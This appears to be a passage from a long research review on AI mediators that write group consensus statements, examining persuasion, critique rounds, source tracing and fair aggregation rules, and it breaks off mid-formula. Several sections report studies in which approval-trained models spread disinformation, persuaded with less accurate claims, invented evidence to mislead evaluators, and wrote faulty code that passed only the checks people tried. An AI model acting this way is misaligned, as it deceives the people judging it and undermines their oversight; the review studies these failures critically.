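Training on a group's preferred text can increase false and inflammatory content even when nobody asks for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a procedure like a mediator's simulated election. Two models with 8 billion parameters wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated readers with different personas chose between them. The models then trained on the majority's choices. In a second version, they also learned to predict the readers' comments on each text.

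The gains in popularity were modest. In the election task, models trained by the second method beat their original versions 53 and 55 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of texts in which GPT-4o, the judge, found each problem before and after that training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
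| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Most problems became more common, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The paper's abstract reports these increases as relative changes, which makes them look larger, and pairs some of them with popularity gains from a different training run. In absolute terms, Qwen's campaign disinformation rose by about 15 texts per thousand. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false, so gaining popularity does not always require inaccuracy.

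Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales text to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), which confirmed part of the popularity gain. Unlike a sales pitch, which has to create a preference for its product, a group statement can win by repeating what its readers already think. A mediator's nearest equivalent to misrepresentation in a sales pitch would be a claim about the group that no participant had made.

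The chatbot that works most like a mediator is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations to create a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change a person's belief. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The participants were UK adults, like DeepMind's, and rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

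Selection made two Llama models more persuasive by 2.32 points on average. It also reduced the accurate share of their factual claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model's total effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to 9, about matching a much larger commercial model. Selection added only about 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. The researchers suggest that those models wrote more uniform replies, which left the reward model with less to choose from. Selection might likewise add little to a mediator built from a modern chatbot, although the chatbot may already be more persuasive.

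The selected replies from the Llama models contained about one more factual claim per conversation, and across the study, replies with more claims tended to persuade more. The inaccuracy looks like a side effect of making more claims. When the researchers told a model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A mediator that favoured statements with more supporting facts could become less accurate in the same way. The outside raters in the Habermas Machine study did not check facts, so their ratings would not reveal a loss of accuracy.

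Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained their reward model to predict movement towards a position fixed in advance, so a reply that restated the user's existing opinion would score nothing. A mediator's reward model would score that reply highly. The mediator also selects once per batch, while the persuasion system chose a reply at every turn of conversations that averaged seven turns.

Training models to imitate persuasive conversations worked less well than selecting for persuasiveness. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the models became no more persuasive, but their share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points. Fine-tuning a generator on texts that people liked, as both DeepMind teams did, may therefore carry less of this risk than the selection step.

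### How far a short statement can move people

A single text is less persuasive than a conversation but can still shift opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, an increase of 41 per cent. The message alone therefore moved people about 7 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-4o had been told to write a persuasive message, whereas an AI mediator isn't told to make a group statement persuasive. Group statements are also usually shorter, but participants read several of them on each question.

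Newer models are strong persuaders in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted opinions on British policy by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders.

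The AI's advantage came mainly from the volume of text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Those debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points, so even short messages can change minds. A mediator that writes one paragraph at a time lacks the advantage of volume, but would gain it if developers replaced the written exchange with an open-ended chat.

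Large shifts of opinion also occur without a mediator. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants prepared for a group discussion with an AI that prompted them to reflect, some used a static alternative, and others had neither. Individual opinions moved by almost the same amount from start to finish in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 on the study's scale). During the discussion, the gap between each group's most extreme members narrowed in every condition, but it narrowed most where people had prepared with the AI (0.56, against 0.45 and 0.37). The researchers acknowledge that opinion changes during the AI preparation could reflect either better thinking or unwanted steering.

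*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes misbehaviour in persuasive models to objectives that reward a change of belief without specifying how to achieve it. Training a mediator to maximize endorsement is even less specific, because it also leaves open whether anyone's belief should change. To test whether a statement fits participants' views or persuades them to adopt new ones, developers could ask some participants to write their opinions and others, with similar views, to rate the finished statement without its supporting arguments. If people endorsed the bare position much less than the full text, the arguments would account for much of the endorsement. Whether that is a fault depends partly on whether the mediator should serve the views people held before reading the arguments or the views they hold afterwards.

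## Do critique rounds and participant checks keep statements faithful?

Critique rounds make group statements more popular and move them towards the minority's position, but experiments so far have not shown that they make the statements more accurate. Participants can object only to errors they notice, and the mediator still chooses the revised statement by predicted approval. Other checks do not depend on whether people like the statement, but researchers have tried few of them on a working mediator.

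### What a comment adds to a rating

A mediator can learn from a rating how much someone approves of a text, but not why. Suppose a resident gives 3 out of 7 to a draft plan to close the high street at weekends. She may oppose any closure, or she may support this one but resent that the draft leaves out the taxi rank she wrote about. In the second case, adding a clause about the taxi rank would satisfy her, but the mediator can't tell from the rating which case it is.

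Ratings and rankings also cover only texts that already exist. A seven-point rating has seven possible values, and four statements can be ranked in 24 orders. By writing a critique such as "You left out the taxi rank", a participant can describe a text that the mediator has not yet written.

In the system described in *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), a language model asks only the people who reject a proposal for their reasons. It then chooses one of five set strategies for revising the text and tries again, while those who accepted the proposal wait. This is efficient if the aim is agreement, but someone who accepts a proposal that misdescribes her views is never asked about it. The Habermas Machine invites comments from every member, including those who liked the draft.

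### Participants preferred the revised statements

In the three main sets of Habermas Machine sessions, participants preferred the winning revision to the winning first draft in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of choices. The preference held after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. At these rates, all five members of a group would prefer the revision in only about one round in eight if they chose independently.

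The revision had an advantage in this comparison because participants read it last, after extra work. People tend to value a result more when they have worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that had not.

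After adjusting for length, participants ranked statements that used the critiques higher than those that did not (b = 0.34, standard error 0.12). If the coefficient is a change in log-odds, using the critiques raised the odds of a better ranking by about 40 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 78 per cent. Participants had made the same effort before reading either version, so effort justification cannot explain the difference.

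It is less clear why people preferred the critique-based text. A participant who asked for a mention of deliveries may find the revision more accurate, or she may enjoy seeing that the group took up her point. Outside judges could help separate these explanations, but the outside raters in this study assessed only statements written without critiques, so their ratings cannot show whether critiques improve accuracy.

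### How much weight the minority received

Tessler and colleagues also measured whose opinions the statements resembled. They used the sentence encoder described earlier, which places each text on a line between disagreeing and agreeing with a position, and worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions would fall where the group statement did. In its simplest form, the minority's weight is

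$$w = \frac{M - s}{M - m}$$

where $s$ is the statement's position, and $M$ and $m$ are the average positions of the majority and the minority. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, and one at 0.64 gives it 0.36. The researchers estimated the weights by regression over many groups, separately for each way a group could split, and then averaged them.

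People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions carried a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques. With a standard error of 0.03, the later weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.42. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors.

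The critiques therefore seem to change what the statements say as well as how people rate them. That does not make the statements more faithful. A weight of 0.36 is further from the group's real make-up than 0.29, so as a report of the balance of opinion the revisions were slightly less accurate. (Whether a mediator should favour minorities on purpose is a separate question.)

A vague statement can also score well on this measure. In the example above, a text that took no side would sit near 0.5 and appear to give the minority half the weight. Tessler and colleagues found that 96 per cent of group statements fell between their members' most extreme opinions. Either compromise or vagueness could produce this result.

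The line also leaves out people's reasons. Suppose one opponent of the closure worries about disabled access and another about trade. A statement could be at exactly the right point on the line without mentioning either worry.

### Errors that draw no critique

Participants in a Habermas Machine session read the group statement but not what the others wrote. Each can tell whether the statement misdescribes their own opinion, but no one in the group can tell whether "a few residents object" is a fair description when two of the five residents object.

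People can also miss errors when the evidence is in front of them, and training for approval can make this more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration using two models with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators judged the models' output from before and after reinforcement learning. They had three minutes for each answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

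The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from judgements of similar answers, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
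|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. Evaluators' comments suggested that the question-answering model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, while the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. In earlier work it had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these errors.

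A mediator's participants have less information to judge by than these evaluators, who could at least consult the passage. But a mediator that picks from 16 drafts has fewer chances to find such tricks than a model in reinforcement learning. In Liang and colleagues' later experiment with a shopping assistant (2025), approval training also made unsupported claims more common.

Even a critique that identifies a real error may not change the result, because the mediator selects the revision by predicting how each person would rank the drafts, now using their critique as well as their opinion. Suppose one of five residents asks for a sentence recording her objection. If the other four slightly prefer the draft without it, that draft wins four to one. The rise in minority weight suggests that majorities often tolerate such additions, but the selection rule doesn't require the mediator to include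 them.

A final vote by the participants can at least catch statements that the reward model overrated. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process in which AI and human experts help Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders prepare joint statements. Because both the AI and the experts could introduce errors or bias, all participants then rate and rank every statement, and no AI is involved in the count. This tests whether participants support the text, but an inaccurate statement would still pass if they liked it.

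### Tracing sentences to what people wrote

Linking each part of a statement to the contributions behind it is a check that does not rely on approval. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a design in which software splits the statement into clauses of 10 to 25 words and scores how similar each clause is to each contribution. The software then removes a likely source and has the mediator write the clause again. If the clause "with access for deliveries" disappears when the shopkeeper's comment is removed, the comment probably mattered. A clause that remains may have come from another participant or from the model.

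Such a system might have flagged the call for public education in the 2022 speed-limit statement. A proposal that nobody in the group made can still be useful, but readers should know that it came from the mediator.

Links from the statement back to its sources can't show what the statement omits, so the design also lets a participant ask what her contribution influenced. It also calculates an "erasure" score, which rises when no clause resembles an important critique. Participants could challenge up to three clauses a round, and people whose views are underrepresented in the group could challenge more. The paper presents the design as a "testable blueprint", so it has not yet been shown to make statements more accurate.

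Simpler forms of tracing are in use for related tasks. The system in *Traceable by Design* (2026) identifies topics in responses to a European Union consultation on consumer law and attaches verbatim passages to each one. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses a tool that answers questions about council meetings with a short AI summary, shown above the relevant public comments and video clips. The tool's designers evaluated its search system on 912 comments from 2023, which tests whether it finds relevant comments but not whether the summary describes them fairly.

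Citations also need checking. For *TracSum* (2025), a collection of medical summaries with sentence-level citations, annotators evaluated about 3,500 items. The researchers sent 741 of them (21 per cent) back for revision because they scored poorly on at least one criterion or the annotators disagreed sharply. A mediator that adds citations automatically would need a similar review, or readers might trust its links without good reason.

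### Letting participants correct the mediator

Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing participants how the reward model predicts they would rank the candidate statements, so that they can correct it. The mediator could also ask a clarifying question when its prediction is uncertain. Participants in a Habermas Machine session already rank the four statements they see, but by then the machine has used unchecked predictions to reject 60 other drafts, 15 for each one shown.

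They suggest exploring this idea but report no trial of it. Even if the predictions were perfect, people could still approve of an inaccurate text.

Experience with another system suggests that many people would not use the option. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user, writes opinions in the user's name and ranks candidate statements. Users can edit all of this at any time, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

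Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had revised one. The records contained only one ranking for each agent in each deliberation, so it seems nobody had corrected a ranking.

The agents' accuracy probably does not explain the lack of corrections. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745, against 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same words, even though nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own tendencies were replacing the information agents had about their users.

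Habermas Machine participants are paid and present during the session, so they would probably correct more than Habermolt's absent users did, but a mediator still should not treat silence as consent. The website also could not distinguish users' corrections of the agent from changes of mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users, which would be just as useful in a critique round. A mediator could then record corrections of its account separately from views that changed after people read its text.

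### AI-written critiques and small groups

An AI critic could compare a statement with every opinion, which no participant can do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest using AI critiques, or debates between AI systems, to check large deliberations, though for mediators this is still only a proposal. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in text summaries.

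*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) had language models write critiques for a mediator in place of one participant or the whole group, then compared the resulting statements with those based on the real critiques. This tests how well the models represent participants, not how well they find errors, because an AI that imitates a participant well would also miss the errors that participant misses.

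Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a benchmark in which picking the best of several answers beat the most successful system of deliberating models by a factor of six, at lower cost.

Merging statements in stages would make a large deliberation easier to check. With the 100 virtual tables described earlier, the ten people at each table could read their table's statement, see whether it described them, and then follow what happened to it at the next level. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a 2021 project in which a version of GPT-3 summarized whole books this way, although it could read only about 1,500 words at a time. They call for tests of the method in real deliberations.

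However, omissions could accumulate. If each of three stages keeps a minority's point 80 per cent of the time, the point reaches the final statement only 51 per cent of the time. Participants would need to check the later statements as well as their own table's.

### How well AI summaries cover minority opinions

Benchmarks can show how often omissions occur without relying on participants to notice them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarizing 3,000 opinions collected from Americans on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. A small model trained on these ratings then scored the remaining summaries from 0 to 1.

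Two kinds of minority views received lower representation scores in an analysis of two questions, with 1,000 new opinions on each. People who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. Opinions with unusual content scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gap for unusual opinions.

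The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10 per cent. Some people who felt alone had written much the same things as others, often while expressing doubt. Other people held unusual views without realizing it, such as one who valued AI's help with fermenting kombucha. A short summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out kombucha, but not the main objection of a sizeable minority. An average score doesn't distinguish between these two omissions.

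The models in this benchmark wrote summaries without trying to win a particular group's endorsement, so minority opinions can lose out even without that objective. The benchmark cannot show how much the objective would add to the problem. The average score, which combined representation with three other qualities, rose with the number of opinions the models read, up to about 100, and then levelled off. This pattern is mild evidence against the fear that summaries get steadily worse as groups get larger.

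*ARC* (2025) also reports omissions in summaries of other long documents, including legal opinions. Every model tested left out some important arguments, though larger models generally covered more.

An AI statement can still cover more views than the text it would replace. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares AI statements with press releases from six Swiss parties on 12 proposals put to a popular vote. The researchers simulated each party's lawmakers, grouped the simulated views into clusters, and counted how many clusters each text covered. The AI statements generally covered more, despite a limit of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), but the advantage varied between parties. Press releases usually present a single party position, however, and real lawmakers might disagree in ways the simulated ones did not.

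The automatic judges behind such comparisons are a weak point. In the American benchmark, the specially trained judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, and those of the best general-purpose model at only about 0.20. Low and colleagues had two language models judge ten ways of producing a group statement, across ten deliberations. One way was a single request to "be specific". One judge rated the resulting statements as representing users better than those from a plain request in 26 per cent of clear verdicts, and the other did so in 87 per cent.

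The same comparison appeared to show a trade-off. Habermolt's own voting method scored highest for representing users, but the two judges rated it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for giving policymakers something to act on. They rated the "be specific" statements 3.9 and 2.9. The trade-off was steep in the first judge's scores but slight in the second's.

Some automatic scores do not measure faithfulness. The scoring guide for *Agora* includes acknowledging different perspectives, but the AI grader's prompt contains only the finished statement. Without the original opinions, the grader can assess whether the statement sounds balanced, but not whether it accurately reflects what the group thinks.

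### Testing whether readers can recover people's views

A more demanding test would measure what an outsider can learn about the group from its statement. Nobody seems to have published such a test of an AI mediator. The ambiguity measure from Dong and colleagues comes closest, but it measures what a statement permits rather than whether it shows who thinks what.

In the high-street example, readers would see the statement and guess how many of the five residents favour closing the street and why the others object. If readers of the vague statement guess that four are in favour when only three are, they are off by 20 percentage points. Researchers would also need guesses from people who had read only the question, because if both groups guess the same, readers have learned nothing about the division from the statement.

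It is harder to test whether a group statement reflects individual positions, because it does not name anyone. Researchers could show readers the statement with ten opinions on the same question, five from the group and five from another group, and ask which five it was based on. Readers who guessed at random would get 2.5 of the five right on average. If the statement were general enough to suit any group, readers would score close to that, however much the participants liked it.

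Different readers may draw different conclusions from the same text, so each statement would need several readers. Dong and colleagues cite work in which different interpreters applying the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time. A low score would not always count against the mediator, because a group statement is meant to express common ground and may properly leave out some disagreements. The mediator could then publish a short account of the disagreements beside the statement, and researchers could test whether readers can work out what the group thinks from the two together.

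## Do minority weighting and fair voting rules help?

Fairer ways of adding up approval can protect minorities that a simple average would neglect, but they cannot correct ratings that flattery or persuasion has inflated. An aggregation rule sets how much each person's approval counts, regardless of why they approved. In small groups, even the benefit to minorities is uncertain, because the most direct comparison of rules found no reliable difference between them.

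### Three welfare rules gave much the same result

The 2022 system applied its welfare rule only after the generator had written its drafts, so Bakker and colleagues could change the rule without retraining. They had the system choose statements by the average of the predicted scores, by their geometric mean and by max-min, which uses only the lowest score. The training data had covered the full range of rules from the average to max-min. Participants rated their agreement with the chosen statements, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate each group's welfare under all three rules. The statement chosen for its predicted average should have had the highest real average, and the max-min choice should have had the highest real minimum.

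Neither happened, and the geometric mean did no better. Three pairs of rules were each judged by three measures, and only one of these nine comparisons had a confidence interval that excluded chance. In that comparison, statements chosen by the average had a better lowest rating than those chosen by max-min, the opposite of what was expected. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily be luck.

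Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already raises the lowest ratings, so the other rules add little. This fits one of their examples, in which four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home and three opposed a ban. The full system, which used the average, wrote that the home is a private space where people should decide for themselves. The four rated this statement 5, 7, 3 and 7. They rated a single draft from the same generator, which proposed a ban where children are present, 4, 6, 2 and 4. The first statement has a higher average and a higher minimum, but it is not obviously more faithful, because it leaves out children, whom two of the four had mentioned.

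Group size may also matter, because an average protects each person less in a larger group. If one person's rating falls by three points, the average falls by 0.6 in a group of five but by only 0.03 in a group of 100. The null result may therefore not hold in the mass deliberations that mediators' designers hope for.

Two other explanations are plausible, although Bakker and colleagues do not discuss them. The 16 drafts came from the same few opinions, so they may have been too similar for the rules to select different ones. The reward model's errors also do more damage under max-min. Errors in five predictions partly cancel in an average, but the minimum depends on a single prediction, often the one furthest below its true value.

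### Giving the minority more weight

Developers could also openly favour the minority. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that when a mediator has a separate voting step, its designers can amplify minority voices by visibly adjusting the voting rule. The critique round already amplifies those voices slightly.

In the high-street example, the outcome could be sensitive to the exact weights. Suppose the mediator takes a weighted average of the ratings, and each of the two opponents of closure counts for more than each of the three supporters. The majority's policy wins if an opponent has less than 1⅓ times a supporter's weight. Between 1⅓ times and twice a supporter's weight, the concrete compromise wins. Above twice, the vague formula wins, because the rule then resembles max-min. A moderate weight would therefore help this group, but the right range depends on ratings that the designers would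 not know in advance.

Giving the opponents more weight does not prevent flattery or persuasion. The vague formula with a compliment added, which every resident rated 5.5, beats all three original statements at equal weights and at every higher weight for the opponents. The version of the majority's policy whose one-sided arguments won over the opponents beats the honest compromise at any weights.

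Voting is also only one of three places where Tessler, Evans and colleagues think a mediator can be unfair. The others are the reward model, which they compare to casting a ballot, and the generator, which they compare to the process that decides who stands for election. A fair voting rule cannot correct for a reward model that mispredicts some people's preferences or a generator that produces no statement representing their views.

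They suggest two partial corrections for wrongly predicted ballots. When the reward model is unsure of someone's view, the system could use the whole range of likely ratings instead of a single guess. It could also use robust aggregation, meaning rules that a few wrong predictions cannot easily sway. They accept that neither fully removes bias in the reward model. Robust rules might even add to the problem, because they could discount a lone dissenter whose rating looks like a prediction error.

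The Habermas Machine prevented exact duplicates among its candidate drafts but had no mechanism to make them cover the group's range of views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues would like the drafts, taken together, to reflect majority and minority opinion in proportion. Two lines of research go further. One publishes several statements instead of one, and the other applies a fairness rule while the text is being written.

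### Several statements instead of one

A mediator that must write a single text for people who disagree has an incentive to blur the disagreement. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, remove that incentive by producing a slate, a short list of statements that each express one position. They prove that their procedure represents every sufficiently large group, assuming the language model writes and predicts perfectly.

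The guarantee, which they call balanced justified representation, works as follows. Suppose $n$ people are to have a slate of $k$ statements. The procedure matches each person to one statement, with equal numbers (give or take one) matched to each. The slate fails if there is a group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people who could all have done better with some other statement $\alpha$, in the sense that for some threshold $\vartheta$

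$$u_i(\alpha) \ \ge\ \vartheta \ >\ u_i(\omega(i)) \qquad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s rating and $\omega(i)$ is the statement matched to that person. The alternative $\alpha$ can be any statement anyone could write, not just one the system considered.

Suppose six residents need a slate of two statements about closing the high street, which three of them support and three oppose. Each side rates its own position 6 and the other side's 2, and everyone rates a vague statement 5. A slate of two vague statements fails because the three supporters make up half the group and would all give 6 to a plain call for closure. A slate with one clear position and one vague statement fails because the three residents on the other side would all give 6 to a clear statement of their own position. Only the slate that states both positions passes.

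Fish and colleagues use a procedure that builds the slate one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements, it finds the statement and the group of 20 people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search with the other 80. For the six residents, it selects the two clear positions. But with a slate of one, the procedure is the same as the max-min rule and selects the vague formula.

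The slate is less helpful to groups too small to fill a place on it. If five residents favour closure and one opposes it, the procedure first matches three supporters to a clear call for closure. The other two supporters and the opponent must share the second statement, and the best text for those three is the vague formula. A longer slate would give the opponent her own statement but would be harder to read.

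A slate can also show roughly how many people hold each view, which a single paragraph of common ground usually doesn't. In a slate of five statements, each stands for a fifth of the group, so a view held by 60 per cent of people should take up about three places. Fish and colleagues allow a slate to repeat a statement for this reason.

Fish and colleagues considered a looser definition, in which a person's claim to representation could be spread over several statements. They rejected it because it would lead to slates of "vague, inoffensive statements". If people count as represented when they mildly agree with most of a slate, a list of truisms would meet the definition. Requiring one statement to capture a person's whole viewpoint prevents this.

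#### How the slate worked in practice

For the trial, 100 Americans described their views on abortion at length, and the system reduced these to five statements. A new sample of 100 Americans then rated the statements, and the researchers matched each person to one statement, with the same number of people per statement. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

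These figures are not comparable with a mediator's endorsement ratings. Each person had five chances of a good match, whereas a group statement has to suit everyone. Participants also said how well a statement captured their viewpoint, which is closer to a question about accuracy than "do you personally agree with this statement?" The researchers made the scale unbalanced, with a favourable midpoint ("well"), so that people could distinguish a statement they generally agreed with from one that matched their views in detail.

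The proof assumes perfect predictions, and the system made reasonably good ones. GPT-4o predicted how each participant would rate a statement from their written answers and their ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. It was worse at picking out people who could agree with one another, so the researchers used a separate clustering method for that step.

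Scale is another difficulty. Fish and colleagues prove that a model cannot provide the guarantee in every case if it reads too few opinions at once. With 100 people and five statements, reading 16 opinions at a time would not be enough, however many times the model did it. But the proof uses contrived cases, with many statements that each please only a few unconnected people. If real opinions are more structured, a random sample is very likely to be enough, and it need not grow with the population.

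It is less clear whether the elaborate procedure works better than a simple prompt. According to Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, participants in the study by Fish and colleagues rated statements that a language model wrote directly from a prompt about as highly as those from the full procedure. Revel and Pénigaud also describe the procedure as the only one so far with a provable guarantee of representation. That guarantee may still be worth having, because a method that performs well on average can fail a particular minority, but average ratings do not show this benefit.

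Researchers have used the method on other subjects. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) describes an earlier application that produced five statements on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users.

People deciding whether to close a street need a proposal that enough of them can accept, and a slate of five accurate statements of position does not give them one. A mediator could publish both a common-ground statement and the slate, so that readers can check what the common-ground statement leaves out.

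### Fairness in the choice of each word

Most mediators write complete drafts and then apply a fairness rule to them. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) objects that this leaves the language model in control of the agenda, because the vote can only choose among texts the model has written. Its appendix reproduces three of the original Habermas Machine's statements beside the opinions behind them. Two of the three repeat most of one participant's opinion almost word for word, and no voting rule can make such a draft represent the other participants.

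Their alternative applies the rule to each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step. The possible statements form a tree in which every branch is a choice of next token. The researchers prompt a separate copy of the language model with each participant's opinion, and the probability that copy gives to a token counts as that participant's support for it. The "MDP" in the title stands for Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choices made in sequence.

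They aim at two different kinds of fairness. The first applies to a lottery over statements and uses an idea from economics called the core. Let $U_i(p)$ be person $i$'s expected benefit from a lottery $p$. The lottery is outside the core if some coalition $S$, given only its proportional share of the probability, could arrange another lottery $p'$ such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p') \ \ge\ U_i(p) \qquad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

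with at least one member strictly better off. Suppose three residents care only for closing the street and two only for keeping it open. A system that always publishes the majority's statement is outside the core, because the two opponents could use their 40 per cent share to give their own statement a 40 per cent chance. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the first statement and a 40 per cent chance of the second is in the core. It is also the lottery with the highest product of expected benefits, and Blair and Larson use this general fact to find core lotteries.

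This kind of lottery is fair before the draw, but the group reads only the statement that is drawn. Two times in five, the residents would receive a "consensus" that most of them reject. The calculation also becomes impractical for long texts. Blair and Larson checked the method on an artificial tree with 81 possible endings, and suggest handling real text in chunks of several tokens. The guarantee then covers only statements that can be built from those chunks, which may exclude the ones everybody would have liked most.

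The second aim is egalitarian welfare, which is the max-min rule again and means finding the statement that does best for the person it suits least. Because the tree is too large to search completely, the researchers tried two shortcuts. Lookahead search examines every continuation a few tokens ahead, takes the first token of the best one, and repeats. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial texts and extends them all. Both could make statements less vague. A system that considered only the next token might keep choosing bland, noncommittal words, because it couldn't take into account that a later qualification can make a contentious opening acceptable.

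The main test used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data and scored each statement by its perplexity for the participant it suited least. Perplexity is lower when the language model simulating that participant assigns the wording a higher probability. Beam search did best, with an average of 2.9, followed by lookahead at 4.2 and the best of four ordinary drafts at 6.4. A prompted version of the Habermas Machine averaged 9.7 and the original 15.7.

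The advantage did not hold up in a further test with five questions, in which the model Gemma wrote the statements and a second model, Llama, also scored them. GPT-4.1 then ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant, and the researchers recorded the worst rank each method received. Lower figures are better in every column, and the table leaves out one method, the best of ten drafts.

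| Method | Gemma's score | Llama's score | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Beam search | 7.8 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Lookahead search | 8.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Habermas Machine design, 5 drafts | 17.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |

Choosing the best of 50 whole drafts by the egalitarian score beat both kinds of word-level search on all three measures. This makes it doubtful that a method has to account for fairness at each word, though the word-level methods are easier to analyse mathematically. Widening the beam from four partial texts to eight made the results worse.

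No participant rated any of these statements. Language models stood in for the participants both when the system wrote the statements and when the researchers judged them. Blair and Larson did compare model-generated scores with people's ratings of statements about abortion. The match improved when the model was given more of a person's opinion, but was still "somewhat low" when it was given all of it.

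Perplexity has a more specific weakness as a measure of faithfulness, because a predictable sentence scores well whoever is supposed to be reading it. One of the three main questions asked whether we live in a golden age of democracy. Two of the five participants said yes, and a third participant said that most Western countries were doing comparatively well. Beam search scored best on this question under a rule meant to protect the least satisfied person, yet its sample statement contradicted most of the group. It began, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". The best of four drafts set out both the progress and the failings, but it came from a method whose average score was more than twice as bad.

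### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging rewards a text for winning approval from people who normally disagree with each other, so a text cannot win with the support of one large faction alone. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are.

The Community Notes algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

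$$\text{rating} = m + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

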